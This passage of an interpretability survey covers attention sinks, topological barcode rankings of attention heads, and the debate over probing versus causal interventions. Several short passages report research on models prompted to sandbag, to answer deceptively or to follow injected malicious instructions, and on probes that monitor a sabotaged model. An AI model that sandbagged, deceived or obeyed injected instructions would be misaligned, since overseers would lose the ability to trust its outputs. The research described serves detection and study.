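Trained models contain many heads with negligible output. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each question, they used a score to identify inactive heads and zeroed them. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The inactive heads differ between inputs, so this does not mean that 12% of heads are always useless.

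Of 12 scores tested for finding inactive heads, the average length of a head's output vectors, relative to other heads in the layer, worked best in eight models and was among the top three in 13. A score based only on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average.

### What does attention to [SEP] mean?

Perez and Reinauer plotted the attention patterns of their three top-ranked heads for ten grammatical and ten ungrammatical sentences. In almost every plot, most of the attention went to [SEP]. They concluded that this attention contains useful information and is not only a way for a head to do nothing.

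The idea that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing, comes from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). Softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to 1, even when the head has nothing relevant to contribute. The paper suggested that BERT sends the attention to [SEP] in those cases. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP], compared with about 1/64 if attention had been uniform.

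In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues thought it unlikely that [SEP] collects information about the whole text for other heads to read, because [SEP] tokens put more than 90% of their own attention on themselves and each other.

Their main evidence is a gradient. If ℒ is BERT's loss on predicting missing words and o_i is the head output at token i, the effect of slightly raising one attention weight is

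$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = (v_j W_O)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}$$

Clark and colleagues found that these gradients were very small for [SEP] from layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high. Given the formula, this could be because the value vector of [SEP] adds almost nothing, or because what it adds barely affects the loss.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found support for the first explanation in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They measured the length of v_jW_O for each token in 992 Wikipedia passages. For [SEP], attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers have also found small sink values in Llama, OLMo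 and vision transformers.

The amount of attention on [SEP] can still affect the loss when the gradient for [SEP] is small, because each row of A sums to 1 and any attention that leaves [SEP] must go to other tokens. Moving a small amount δ from [SEP] to token k changes the loss by about δ(g_ik − g_i,SEP). If g_i,SEP is 0 and g_ik is −2, moving 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.2. Although [SEP] itself contributes nothing here, its weight determines how much the other tokens contribute.

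### How both readings can hold

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, express this as a gate. If the sink s has a value vector of zero, the weighted average at token i is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}v_j = (1 - A_{is})\sum_{j \neq s}\tilde{A}_{ij}v_j$$

where Ã is the attention on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The factor G_i = 1 − A_is works like a volume control. At 0.05 the head is nearly silent, and at 0.8 it contributes most of what it could.

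For a head with a strong sink, the H0 barcode is the list of these gate values. Suppose every other token puts more than half its attention on [SEP], while [SEP] attends mostly to itself. Any link between two ordinary tokens then has a weight below 0.5, so it is weaker than either token's link to [SEP]. The minimum spanning tree is therefore a star centred on [SEP], and token i's bar has length 1 − A_i,SEP, which is G_i. Perez and Reinauer also note that each bar marks the point at which a token joins [SEP].

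Suppose a head responds to direct objects. In *She read books*, the words *She* and *read* put 0.95 of their attention on [SEP], while *books* puts 0.60 on [SEP] and 0.40 on *read*. Ignoring BERT's opening marker, the bars are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. In the ungrammatical *She slept books*, the verb cannot take an object, so every word puts 0.95 on [SEP] and all three bars are 0.05. The head does almost nothing in the ungrammatical sentence, as Clark and colleagues would expect, and its inactivity is informative about the label, as Perez and Reinauer would expect. Whether the model needs the head depends on what the value vector of *read* contributes in the grammatical sentence, which the bars do not measure.

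Real heads behave similarly on different kinds of text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) shows a head whose attention is varied on computer code but collapses onto the first token on Wikipedia text. Its barcodes should therefore separate code from prose easily. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which zeroing such a head did not change the loss on Wikipedia text, where the head was dormant. A study that ablated such a head only on prose would find no effect, even if ablating it on code might have a large one.

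*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* also proves that softmax models cannot avoid sinks in one kind of task, where the model must respond to a trigger and otherwise do nothing. At some position without a trigger, at least one layer must put nearly all its attention on the first token. Models that use ReLU instead of softmax do not need a sink.

A strong sink also affects loops. In a filtration that adds stronger links first and fills in triangles, no loop lasts if every link between two ordinary tokens is weaker than both tokens' links to the sink, because each such link completes a triangle with the sink that is filled at once. A difference in H1 bars between two classes may therefore reflect only a difference in sink strength. A blog post, *Attention Sinks Play Topologically Important Roles in Current LLM Architecture* (2025), reports that masking the sink in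 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct created loops in some heads and destroyed them in others, but its author cautions that the analysis seems to hold only for the model and prompt used.

### Not every sink is a no-op

The same star-shaped barcode can come from a head with a large output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish no-op sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero, from broadcast sinks, which add roughly the same substantial vector to every token that attends to them. They prove that a strong sink can only be a no-op if its value vector is short. If every token in question puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the sink and the outputs have length at most δ, then

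$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

where V_max is the length of the longest value vector. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V_max = 1, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.16 long.

They found both types in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. Zeroing the value vector of a no-op sink hardly changed the final representations of the image, while zeroing the value vector of a broadcast sink changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with the one from another image had a much smaller effect. The broadcast was therefore largely the same for every image, so a head with a broadcast sink could have a large effect under zero ablation and a small one under resample ablation.

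Language models also seem to have different kinds of sinks. Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value vector in two models and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks.

| Model | No change | Zeroed only in heads with average sink weight above 0.75 | Zeroed in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |

The first token's value was not needed in the heads with the strongest sinks, as the no-op reading predicts. Fu and colleagues call the drop in performance from zeroing this value in all heads negligible, but Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 75.42 to 50.27. Some heads with weaker sinks must therefore use the value.

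Evidence that removing a sink harms a model is harder to interpret. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) suppressed the sink in two audio-visual models by altering its key vectors, and performance fell on two benchmarks. The paper argues that a short vector is not necessarily irrelevant. But the no-op reading predicts the same fall, because the displaced attention goes to tokens with substantial values and activates heads that should have been inactive. Fesser and colleagues saw this in their no-op sinks, where blocking attention to the sink was considerably more disruptive than zeroing its value.

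Sinks may also partly explain why topological hallucination detectors succeed. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a logistic regression on how much attention the strongest sinks in each head receive. It beat the other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. One of those detectors used the same topological divergence as TOHA and often came close. For Llama-3.2-3B on one question-answering dataset, for example, its AUROC was 0.846, against 0.847 for the regression. Links to a sink are short, so the spanning tree used to compute the divergence tends to include them.

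In some layers, the sinks this detector relied on most were associated with larger head outputs in hallucinated answers, so not all of these sinks look like no-ops. Binkowski and colleagues stress that the signal is correlational and propose ablations to test whether the sinks contribute to hallucination.

None of these experiments settles what Perez and Reinauer's top heads do. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) attributes the vertical stripes in fine-tuned BERT's attention patterns to pretraining rather than to reasoning about the task. The stripes could still vary in strength with grammaticality, which would be enough for a classifier to predict the label. Measuring the value vectors of [SEP] and the other tokens in these three heads would be a first step towards finding out whether that variation affects the model's output.

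### Information from earlier layers

A head's attention pattern can predict the label because an earlier part of the model has already computed it. Suppose that layer 3 of a fine-tuned BERT writes a number g into the residual stream, +1 for acceptable sentences and −1 for unacceptable ones, and that the final logit is 3g plus small contributions from other components. A head in layer 10 also receives g through its queries. In this head, tokens put 0.95 of their attention on [SEP] when g is +1 and 0.80 when g is −1, but the head's output changes the logit by at most 0.1.

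The layer-10 head's bars are 0.05 long for acceptable sentences and 0.20 for unacceptable ones, so their length predicts the label perfectly. Ablating that head changes the logit by at most 0.1 and never changes the answer, but reversing g in layer 3 reverses the answer every time. The residual stream carries g directly to the output, and the layer-10 head's attention pattern is a side effect.

A BERT classifier normally computes its answer from the final vector of one token, [CLS], at the start of the input. No step after the last attention layer moves information between tokens, so only the [CLS] row of each last-layer attention pattern can affect the answer. For a sentence of 11 tokens, about the average in CoLA, any change to the other ten rows would leave BERT's classification the same, but the barcode depends on all 11 rows.

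In the ranking by Cherniavskii and colleagues, the most important component consisted mainly of features from last-layer heads. Most of the attention weights behind those features cannot have influenced BERT's classification of the sentence. Similarly, in a model that generates text, only the last token's row of attention weights in the last layer can affect the next word.

The evidence for earlier layers is indirect. The Matthews correlation of the classifier that used only mean H0 bars rose from 0.338 to 0.635 when BERT was fine-tuned on acceptability. Perez and Reinauer's classifier also improved when they fine-tuned BERT for longer, and its top heads were mostly in the later layers, where attention patterns can reflect the most computation from earlier layers.

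These results would fit late heads receiving a classification already computed in earlier layers, but they would also fit fine-tuning having changed the late heads because BERT relies on them. The patterns cannot simply be copies of BERT's final answer, since the topological classifier was often still correct when an adversarial attack made BERT answer wrongly. Deciding between the explanations would require changing what the earlier layers pass on and measuring the effect on the barcodes and on BERT's answer.

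### Length and prefixes

Text length affects a head's barcode even if the head's attention does not depend on the words. Suppose that a head in BERT spreads its attention evenly, so that every weight is 1/n. With 10 tokens, its H0 barcode has nine bars of length 0.90. With 20 tokens, it has 19 bars of length 0.95. The sum of the bar lengths rises from 8.1 to 18.05, and the mean also depends on text length, rising from 0.90 to 0.95. If the unacceptable sentences in a dataset are shorter on average, this head's barcode predicts acceptability better than chance.

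This follows from the definitions, but how much a classifier benefits from it depends on the dataset. Comparing sentences with the same number of tokens removes the problem. Matching the number of words is not enough, because BERT splits some words into several tokens.

Adding a prefix to a text changes both its length and its content. In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) study prefixes meant to make a model "sandbag" (perform worse than it could), such as a warning that high performance may lead to compliance reviews. They compared the attention barcodes of restaurant and business reviews with and without such prefixes, using up to 50 texts per condition. Loops tended to be shorter-lived with the prefix. They call this "topological compression" and interpret it as disruption of the model's attention structure.

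A harmless prefix of the same length might have a similar effect. The difference appeared in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which do not write answers and so cannot follow an instruction to perform badly. The added text is therefore more likely than sandbagging to be the common cause in all the models. Tsai and colleagues also tested prefixes that inject malicious instructions into coding requests. In their example, the safe request also has a short prefix, which makes the comparison fairer, although the wording still differs.

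### Heads that matter but have uninformative barcodes

A barcode does not change when one relabels the tokens. If P is a permutation matrix, which puts the tokens in a different order, then

$$\text{barcode}(PAP^{\top}) = \text{barcode}(A)$$

Relabeling the tokens does not change the barcode, because the edges still enter at the same distances, join pieces of the same sizes and close the same loops. But the model's output often depends on which token a head attends to.

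A simplified version of the indirect object task has four tokens, *Mary*, *John*, *gave* and *to*. The model processes them from left to right and has to predict a name at *to*. The last two rows of the table show the same head on two inputs.

| | Mary | John | gave | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mary** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **John** | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| **gave** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| **to**, input 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
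| **to**, input 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With an attention weight of 1, the value vector of *Mary* would add 4 to the logit difference (the logit of *Mary* minus that of *John*), and the value vector of *John* would subtract 4. The other tokens and the rest of the model add nothing to this difference. On input 1, the head adds 0.70 × 4 − 0.10 × 4 = 2.4, and the model outputs *Mary*. On input 2, the head subtracts 2.4, and the model outputs *John*.

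On input 1, *to* joins *Mary* at distance 0.3, *John* joins them at 0.7, and *gave* joins at 0.8. On input 2, *Mary* and *John* swap places, and the distances stay the same. Both inputs have H0 bars of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and their remaining edges close loops at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Although the head determines the answer, its barcode contains no information about which answer it is.

The example works because the rest of the graph treats the two names alike. After merging the two directions, every other token k must have equally strong links to both names, apart from the token whose attention moves:

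$$w(k, \text{Mary}) = w(k, \text{John}) \quad \text{for all } k \text{ other than } \textit{Mary}, \textit{John} \text{ and } \textit{to}$$

Here the condition applies only to *gave*, which puts 0.20 of its attention on each name. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For example, if *gave* put 0.50 on *Mary* and 0.10 on *John*, both inputs would have the same H0 bars of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

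The name movers in GPT-2 small come close to this example. Zhang and Nanda found that swapping the names in a prompt also swaps them in these heads' attention patterns. To the extent that the swap is exact, the barcodes cannot show which name the heads copy, although copying the right name is the heads' main contribution to the task.

TOHA's divergence has the same limitation within the prompt. Suppose a source text mentions the years 1912 and 1921, and a copying head puts 0.8 of its attention on one of them as the model writes a date. The distance to the prompt is 0.2 whether that year is right or wrong, so this kind of hallucination would not show up in the head's divergence.

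Cherniavskii and colleagues compute a divergence called RTD for pairs of sentences. RTD matches tokens by position, so relabelling the tokens of only one sentence can change the divergence. But their decision rule for components depends only on the lengths of the two spanning trees, which relabelling does not change.

### Direction and content

Merging the two attention weights between each pair of tokens discards the direction of attention. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one. If every token put all its attention on that neighbour, and the one token without such a neighbour attended to itself, both kinds of head would produce the same chain, in which all n − 1 bars have length 0. But at *bites* in *dog bites man*, the previous-token head copies information from *dog*,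 while the next-token head copies it from *man*.

Keeping the direction of the edges would not separate these two heads either, because reversing the tokens turns one chain into the other. Perez and Reinauer tried a directed filtration on CoLA, and it did about as well as the undirected one (80.7% against 81.2% after 4 epochs). They suggest that differences in the scale of the persistence images may have limited its performance. The result shows only that direction did not help their classifier, since BERT itself always has the full attention pattern.

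If a head always attends to the previous token, its barcode depends only on the number of tokens, so the barcode cannot predict the label among sentences of equal length. The head's output still changes with the words, because the value vectors do. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, induction heads depended on such a head in an earlier layer. A ranking by barcodes would put this kind of head at the bottom even if the model depended heavily on it.

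A broadcast sink's barcode can stay the same while the content it broadcasts varies. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add a transformed copy of one source token to every position. In the solution they illustrate, the first layer directs nearly all attention to the source, whose value vector is about as long as those of other tokens. This attention forms a star whose barcode has the same short bars whichever token is the source and whatever that token contains.

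BERT also reduces the contribution of common words, mainly by giving them shorter value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found that this rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of the transformed value vectors but only 0.06 with attention weight. Shortening a head's value vectors does not directly change that head's barcode.

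## What does the debate over probing teach about topological rankings?

Topological classifiers resemble an older tool, the probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, usually the vector of one token at one layer, to predict a property such as part of speech or tense. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, adds a constant and picks the class with the highest score. Replacing the vector with barcode features gives the linear topological classifier that Cherniavskii and colleagues used. Researchers have argued for years about what a probe's success shows about the model, so many of the objections to topological rankings have already been debated for probes.

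### What a probe's accuracy can mean

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, whatever the model's states represent. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that *dog* might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label, but it can still do well on new sentences because the same words recur. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

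They tried this on ELMo, a language model from before BERT:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the control task, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognize from the first.

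Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that reached 74.48% on random word labels, which would make it the least selective probe compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a model's states cannot contain random labels. If a state identifies the word, it also determines any label that depends only on the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a score that penalizes a probe for both complexity and errors.

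Even a selective probe may find information that the model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. With one architecture, a probe could still tell past from present tense in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probe reached 82.9% when the model had trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

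Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors that training started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, the accuracy of a similar probe fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. BERT's pretraining could likewise be the source of information in the barcodes. A head in a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews might still have barcodes that predict grammaticality, even if grammaticality is useless for judging the reviews.

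### Removing the property

The next step was to take the property out and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's states and measured the effect on its word predictions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to whether BERT needed it. If w is the direction that a linear probe has learned, one step of the erasure is

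$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

Suppose a state is (3, 1) after a plural subject and (1, 1) after a singular one, and a probe has learned w = (1, 1), which gives scores of 4 and 2. Erasing w turns the states into (1, −1) and (0, 0). The old probe now gives both a score of 0, but a new probe can still tell them apart by their first number. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Because a new probe can still find the property, Elazar and colleagues repeated the erasure with fresh probes. In this example, a second round turns both states into (0, 0), which removes the property along with everything else the states contained.

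The method can thus go wrong by erasing too little or too much. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the familiar problem of redundancy. Behaviour may stay the same after the erasure because the model has another copy of the information.

A parallel dispute concerned attention weights. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could lead to the same prediction, while Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the highest weights often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that an explanation can be plausible, matching what people expect, without being faithful to what the model computes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes the dispute as a reason researchers turned to ablation. Barez and colleagues extend the doubt to classifiers that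 receive attention patterns as input. If attention does not drive the model's behaviour, what such a classifier picks up may not matter to the model either. But the dispute was mostly about which tokens matter to a prediction, while a topological ranking is about heads. A head can be important even if its largest weights are on the wrong tokens.

### Decodable but inert, and the reverse

Later experiments measured decodability and causal effect in the same model. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The model has one token per image patch and a [CLS] token for the answer. In a typical test, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other only the square. Copying the square's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run at a middle layer changed the model's count from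 1 to 2, although the square looks the same in both images.

At those layers, linear probes recovered the count poorly from the shapes' tokens. In the final layers the probes exceeded 90%, but copying the tokens no longer had any effect. Probes could recover the count from the [CLS] token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

Some of this mismatch arises because the model answers from [CLS], so whatever a shape's token contains after the last attention layer comes too late to affect the answer. The same is true of most rows of BERT's last attention patterns. In the middle layers, the token seems to carry a rough signal that there are more shapes. In a test with three shapes, copying one token raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A probe that has to name the exact number from 1 to 10 would score poorly on such a signal.

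Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, come closer to the problem of ranking heads because they started from one successful probe and ranked its components. The probe separates true from false statements inside Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the model is prompted to answer deceptively. They split the model's state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of 16,384.

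They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common, where chance would give fewer than one. Then they ablated sets of 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
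| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and strength of activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

With 54 features from both lists, 27% of answers flipped. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the flips were not a sign of general confusion. When Tiwari and colleagues built the lists on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and an equal number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 8.5%. This gap was smaller than in the main experiment.

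Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe was relevant to the model. The ranking by alignment failed, and it leaves out how strongly a feature activates. In Gemma, taking activation into account nearly tripled the effect of the chosen features. Perez and Reinauer's gradient score for heads similarly leaves out how much a pixel varies between sentences.

Tiwari and colleagues also explain why they did not use logistic regression as their probe. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% regardless of the penalty on large weights, but the features with the largest weights changed. The top-30 lists with no penalty and with the strongest penalty shared only about four features, an overlap of 0.07. Ranking heads by logistic regression weights will probably have a similar problem, since heads' barcode features are also strongly correlated.

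The most lopsided result comes from Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates image tokens from text tokens and erased it while the model answered text-only questions. Erasing it at layer 5 cut accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following directions but raised it by 5.6 points on Boolean logic. The loss on the directions task was at most 6.0 points at layers 0 to 4, and there was none at layer 20. Yet a probe with access to the full state distinguished the two kinds of question with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers.

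As Zhang and colleagues point out, the probe could score perfectly without any spatial information, because one task uses words like *left* and *forward* and the other uses words like *True* and *and*. The example is therefore as much a reason for caution about labels as about causality. When they probed only the directions questions for whether the route ends ahead of or behind the start, accuracy at layer 5 was 84.2%, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer.

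Another model in the same study, Qwen3-VL-8B, shows the opposite mismatch. At layer 8, a probe given only the state's component along the causal direction distinguished the two tasks with 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. A ranking by decodability would have put the causal direction near the bottom. But in an intervention on another pair of tasks, none of 100 random directions matched the effect of the causal one.

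### Interventions can mislead too

Chameleon-7B's loss at layer 5 also needs careful interpretation. The erasure lowered the model's score on the directions task from 42.0% to 14.4%. The questions ask whether a route returns to its start, so guessing yes or no should get about half of them right. A score so far below half suggests that the model often gave answers in the wrong form or leaned towards the wrong answer, which could happen without it losing track of a position. The intact logic score is evidence against a general breakdown, however.

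Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, offer a rare example of researchers who declared their own intervention uninterpretable. They studied chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Probes can sometimes recover the final answer early in this text, which others have taken as a sign that the model has already decided. Han and colleagues suspected that such probes might pick up the option that the model is about to mention. On a synthetic task, they trained probes on the states of Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong option for the first time. The probes identified that option in 96.6% of cases and the final answer in 22.1%, where guessing would give 18.6%. (In a different set-up, with the larger Qwen3-8B and exam questions, the final answer was the easier of the two to recover.)

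Han and colleagues then tried to show that the decoded signal controls the model's behaviour, by pushing layer-20 states in the direction that should make the probe prefer another option. Before looking at the main result, they had set a check that the push could change the answer when applied at the point where the model writes it. The push changed none of 400 answers, though it did alter the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere in the text. Because the check failed, they drew no causal conclusion in either direction. Without the check, a reader could easily have taken the null result as proof that the signal was irrelevant.

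In a cruder intervention, they replaced the whole state before a mention of one option with the state from before a mention of another. The model then named that other option in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. They consider this success close to expected, because the state just before a word has to contain whatever the model needs to produce that word. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, but they do not conclude that the answer is independent of the state, because they had not fixed in advance how small an effect would count as none.

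A successful intervention also does not establish what the component contributes. Huang and Chang observe that patching shows that a token influences the prediction, but not whether it carries reliable information about the task or only some intermediate signal. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a model's refusal of harmful requests to explain what probes and interventions can each establish. A probe that predicts refusal from some layer shows that refusal is decodable there. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, that shows only that this intervention has that effect under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

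This is a good argument for using the two methods together. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses, which patching or steering can then test. They also accept probes on their own where the goal is only detection. Simple linear probes have predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to misbehave, and this kind of monitoring doesn't require an explanation of the misbehaviour. Likewise, a hallucination detector like TOHA needs no causal evidence unless someone claims that its heads cause or prevent hallucinations.

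### How far the analogy goes

As with probing, information can be decodable from a barcode even if the model does not use it. The concern about capacity also applies, but more to some methods than to others. AlMarri's features give a linear classifier 1,440 numbers per sentence, and with that many independent features it could fit any labels on up to 1,441 training sentences. TOHA and the rule that prefers the sentence with shorter bars train no weights, so selection bias in the choice of heads is the greater danger for them.

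In other respects, a topological ranking is weaker evidence than a probe. A probe on the residual stream receives the same vector as the model's next layer. If a linear probe can find tense in that vector, the next layer could extract tense with a single matrix multiplication, whether or not it does. No layer receives a barcode. To compute one, later layers would need the attention pattern and then its spanning tree. A successful topological classifier therefore does not show that the information is available to the rest of the model.

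A probe on the head's output, like those Kushnareva and colleagues trained for BERT's heads, would be closer to ordinary probing. It takes little effort and could be the first test of a head flagged by its topological features. If the probe fails to predict the label where the barcode succeeds, the head may not pass the label information in its attention pattern to later layers in a form they can easily use.

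Amnesic probing has no direct counterpart for barcodes. The erasure formula works because the probe's direction w and the model's state h are vectors in the same space. A topological classifier's weights apply to bar lengths, and one cannot subtract a bar length from the residual stream. Editing the attention pattern until its barcode is the same for both classes would not be a single, well-defined way to remove the head's topology, because many patterns share a barcode and can lead to very different outputs. In the example with *Mary* and *John*, two patterns with identical bars gave logit differences of 2.4 and −2.4.

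For small changes there is at least a direction in which to move. If T is the spanning tree and w_e the merged weight of edge e, the total length of the H0 bars is

$$L = \sum_{e \in T}(1 - w_e), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_e} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } e \in T \\ \phantom{-}0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lowering the weights along the tree lengthens the bars. But the tree differs from sentence to sentence, so there is no fixed direction to erase in all of them. As with attention moved away from [SEP], any weight taken from a tree edge also has to go to other tokens, whose value vectors then change the head's output in ways unrelated to the length of the bars.

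### A control task for barcodes

Control tasks also work for classifiers trained on barcodes, but the random labels need to be chosen carefully. If each sentence had its own random label, nothing a classifier memorized would help it with new sentences, so it would score at chance and every topological classifier would look selective. In *Refit the Probe*, for example, control probes trained on labels shuffled across whole sequences scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a two-way task. Shuffled labels are useful instead for checking whether the best of many heads beats chance.

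Random labels for individual words would be too easy a test, because a barcode does not record which tokens its bars belong to, so the classifier would have trouble recognizing the words. The control label has to depend on something that recurs across sentences and that barcodes reveal, most obviously the number of tokens.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a template for checking whether a probe relies on a shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying a state from a chain of thought will lead to the right answer. Copies from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat the second control, with average AUROC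 margins of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

For barcodes, token count can take the place of position. Let n(s) be the number of tokens in sentence s and y(s) its real label. The two controls are then

$$\text{length control: } y'(s) = C(n(s)) \qquad\qquad \text{within-length control: } y'(s) = y(\pi(s))$$

where C assigns a random label to each length, and π shuffles sentences that have the same length. In both cases one trains a new classifier on y′ with the same barcodes and settings, and subtracts its accuracy on held-out sentences from the accuracy with the real labels.

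Suppose that half the sentences in a dataset have 10 tokens and the other half have 20, and that 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones are acceptable. If a head's barcode encodes only length, a classifier can use it to label short sentences "acceptable" and long ones "unacceptable", which is right 70% of the time. Shuffling the labels within each length leaves this accuracy at 70%, so the head's selectivity is 0. Suppose that another head's barcode encodes some grammatical information but not length, and that a classifier using it reaches 68%. On the shuffled labels, that classifier can do no better than answer "acceptable" every time, which is right 60% of the time, so the head's selectivity is 8 points. Accuracy ranks the first head higher and selectivity ranks the second higher, much as the two measures ranked ELMo's layers differently.

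The length control is better suited to comparing classifiers. If a convolutional network solves it and a linear classifier on the same barcodes does not, the network can exploit sentence length in ways that the linear classifier cannot. The objection from *Probing via Prompting* also applies, because a high control score partly reflects what the barcodes contain, but this objection matters less when the aim is to rule out length as an explanation. Neither control covers other shortcuts, such as a recurring sentence template or a punctuation mark, but one could build the same pair of controls for each.

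Han and colleagues used another check that would suit barcodes when a classifier fails. To test whether their probe could have detected the final answer, they added an artificial answer signal to the states and retrained it. A signal at a tenth of full strength raised accuracy from 22.1% to 31.7%, so the probe would have detected a weak signal of that kind. A topological version could slightly shorten one bar in the barcode of every acceptable sentence and retrain the classifier. If the classifier missed even a large planted difference, the training would be at fault. This would have been a useful test of Perez and Reinauer's classifiers that fell to 30.9% accuracy without the top 70 heads.

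## What happens when heads chosen by a predictive score are ablated?

To test a topological ranking directly, researchers would select heads by their barcodes, ablate or patch those heads in the language model, and measure a target behaviour. As of early December 2026, no such study appears to exist. Six differently worded arXiv searches found none, but they would have missed work that appeared only in journals or on websites, or that describes barcodes in unusual terms.

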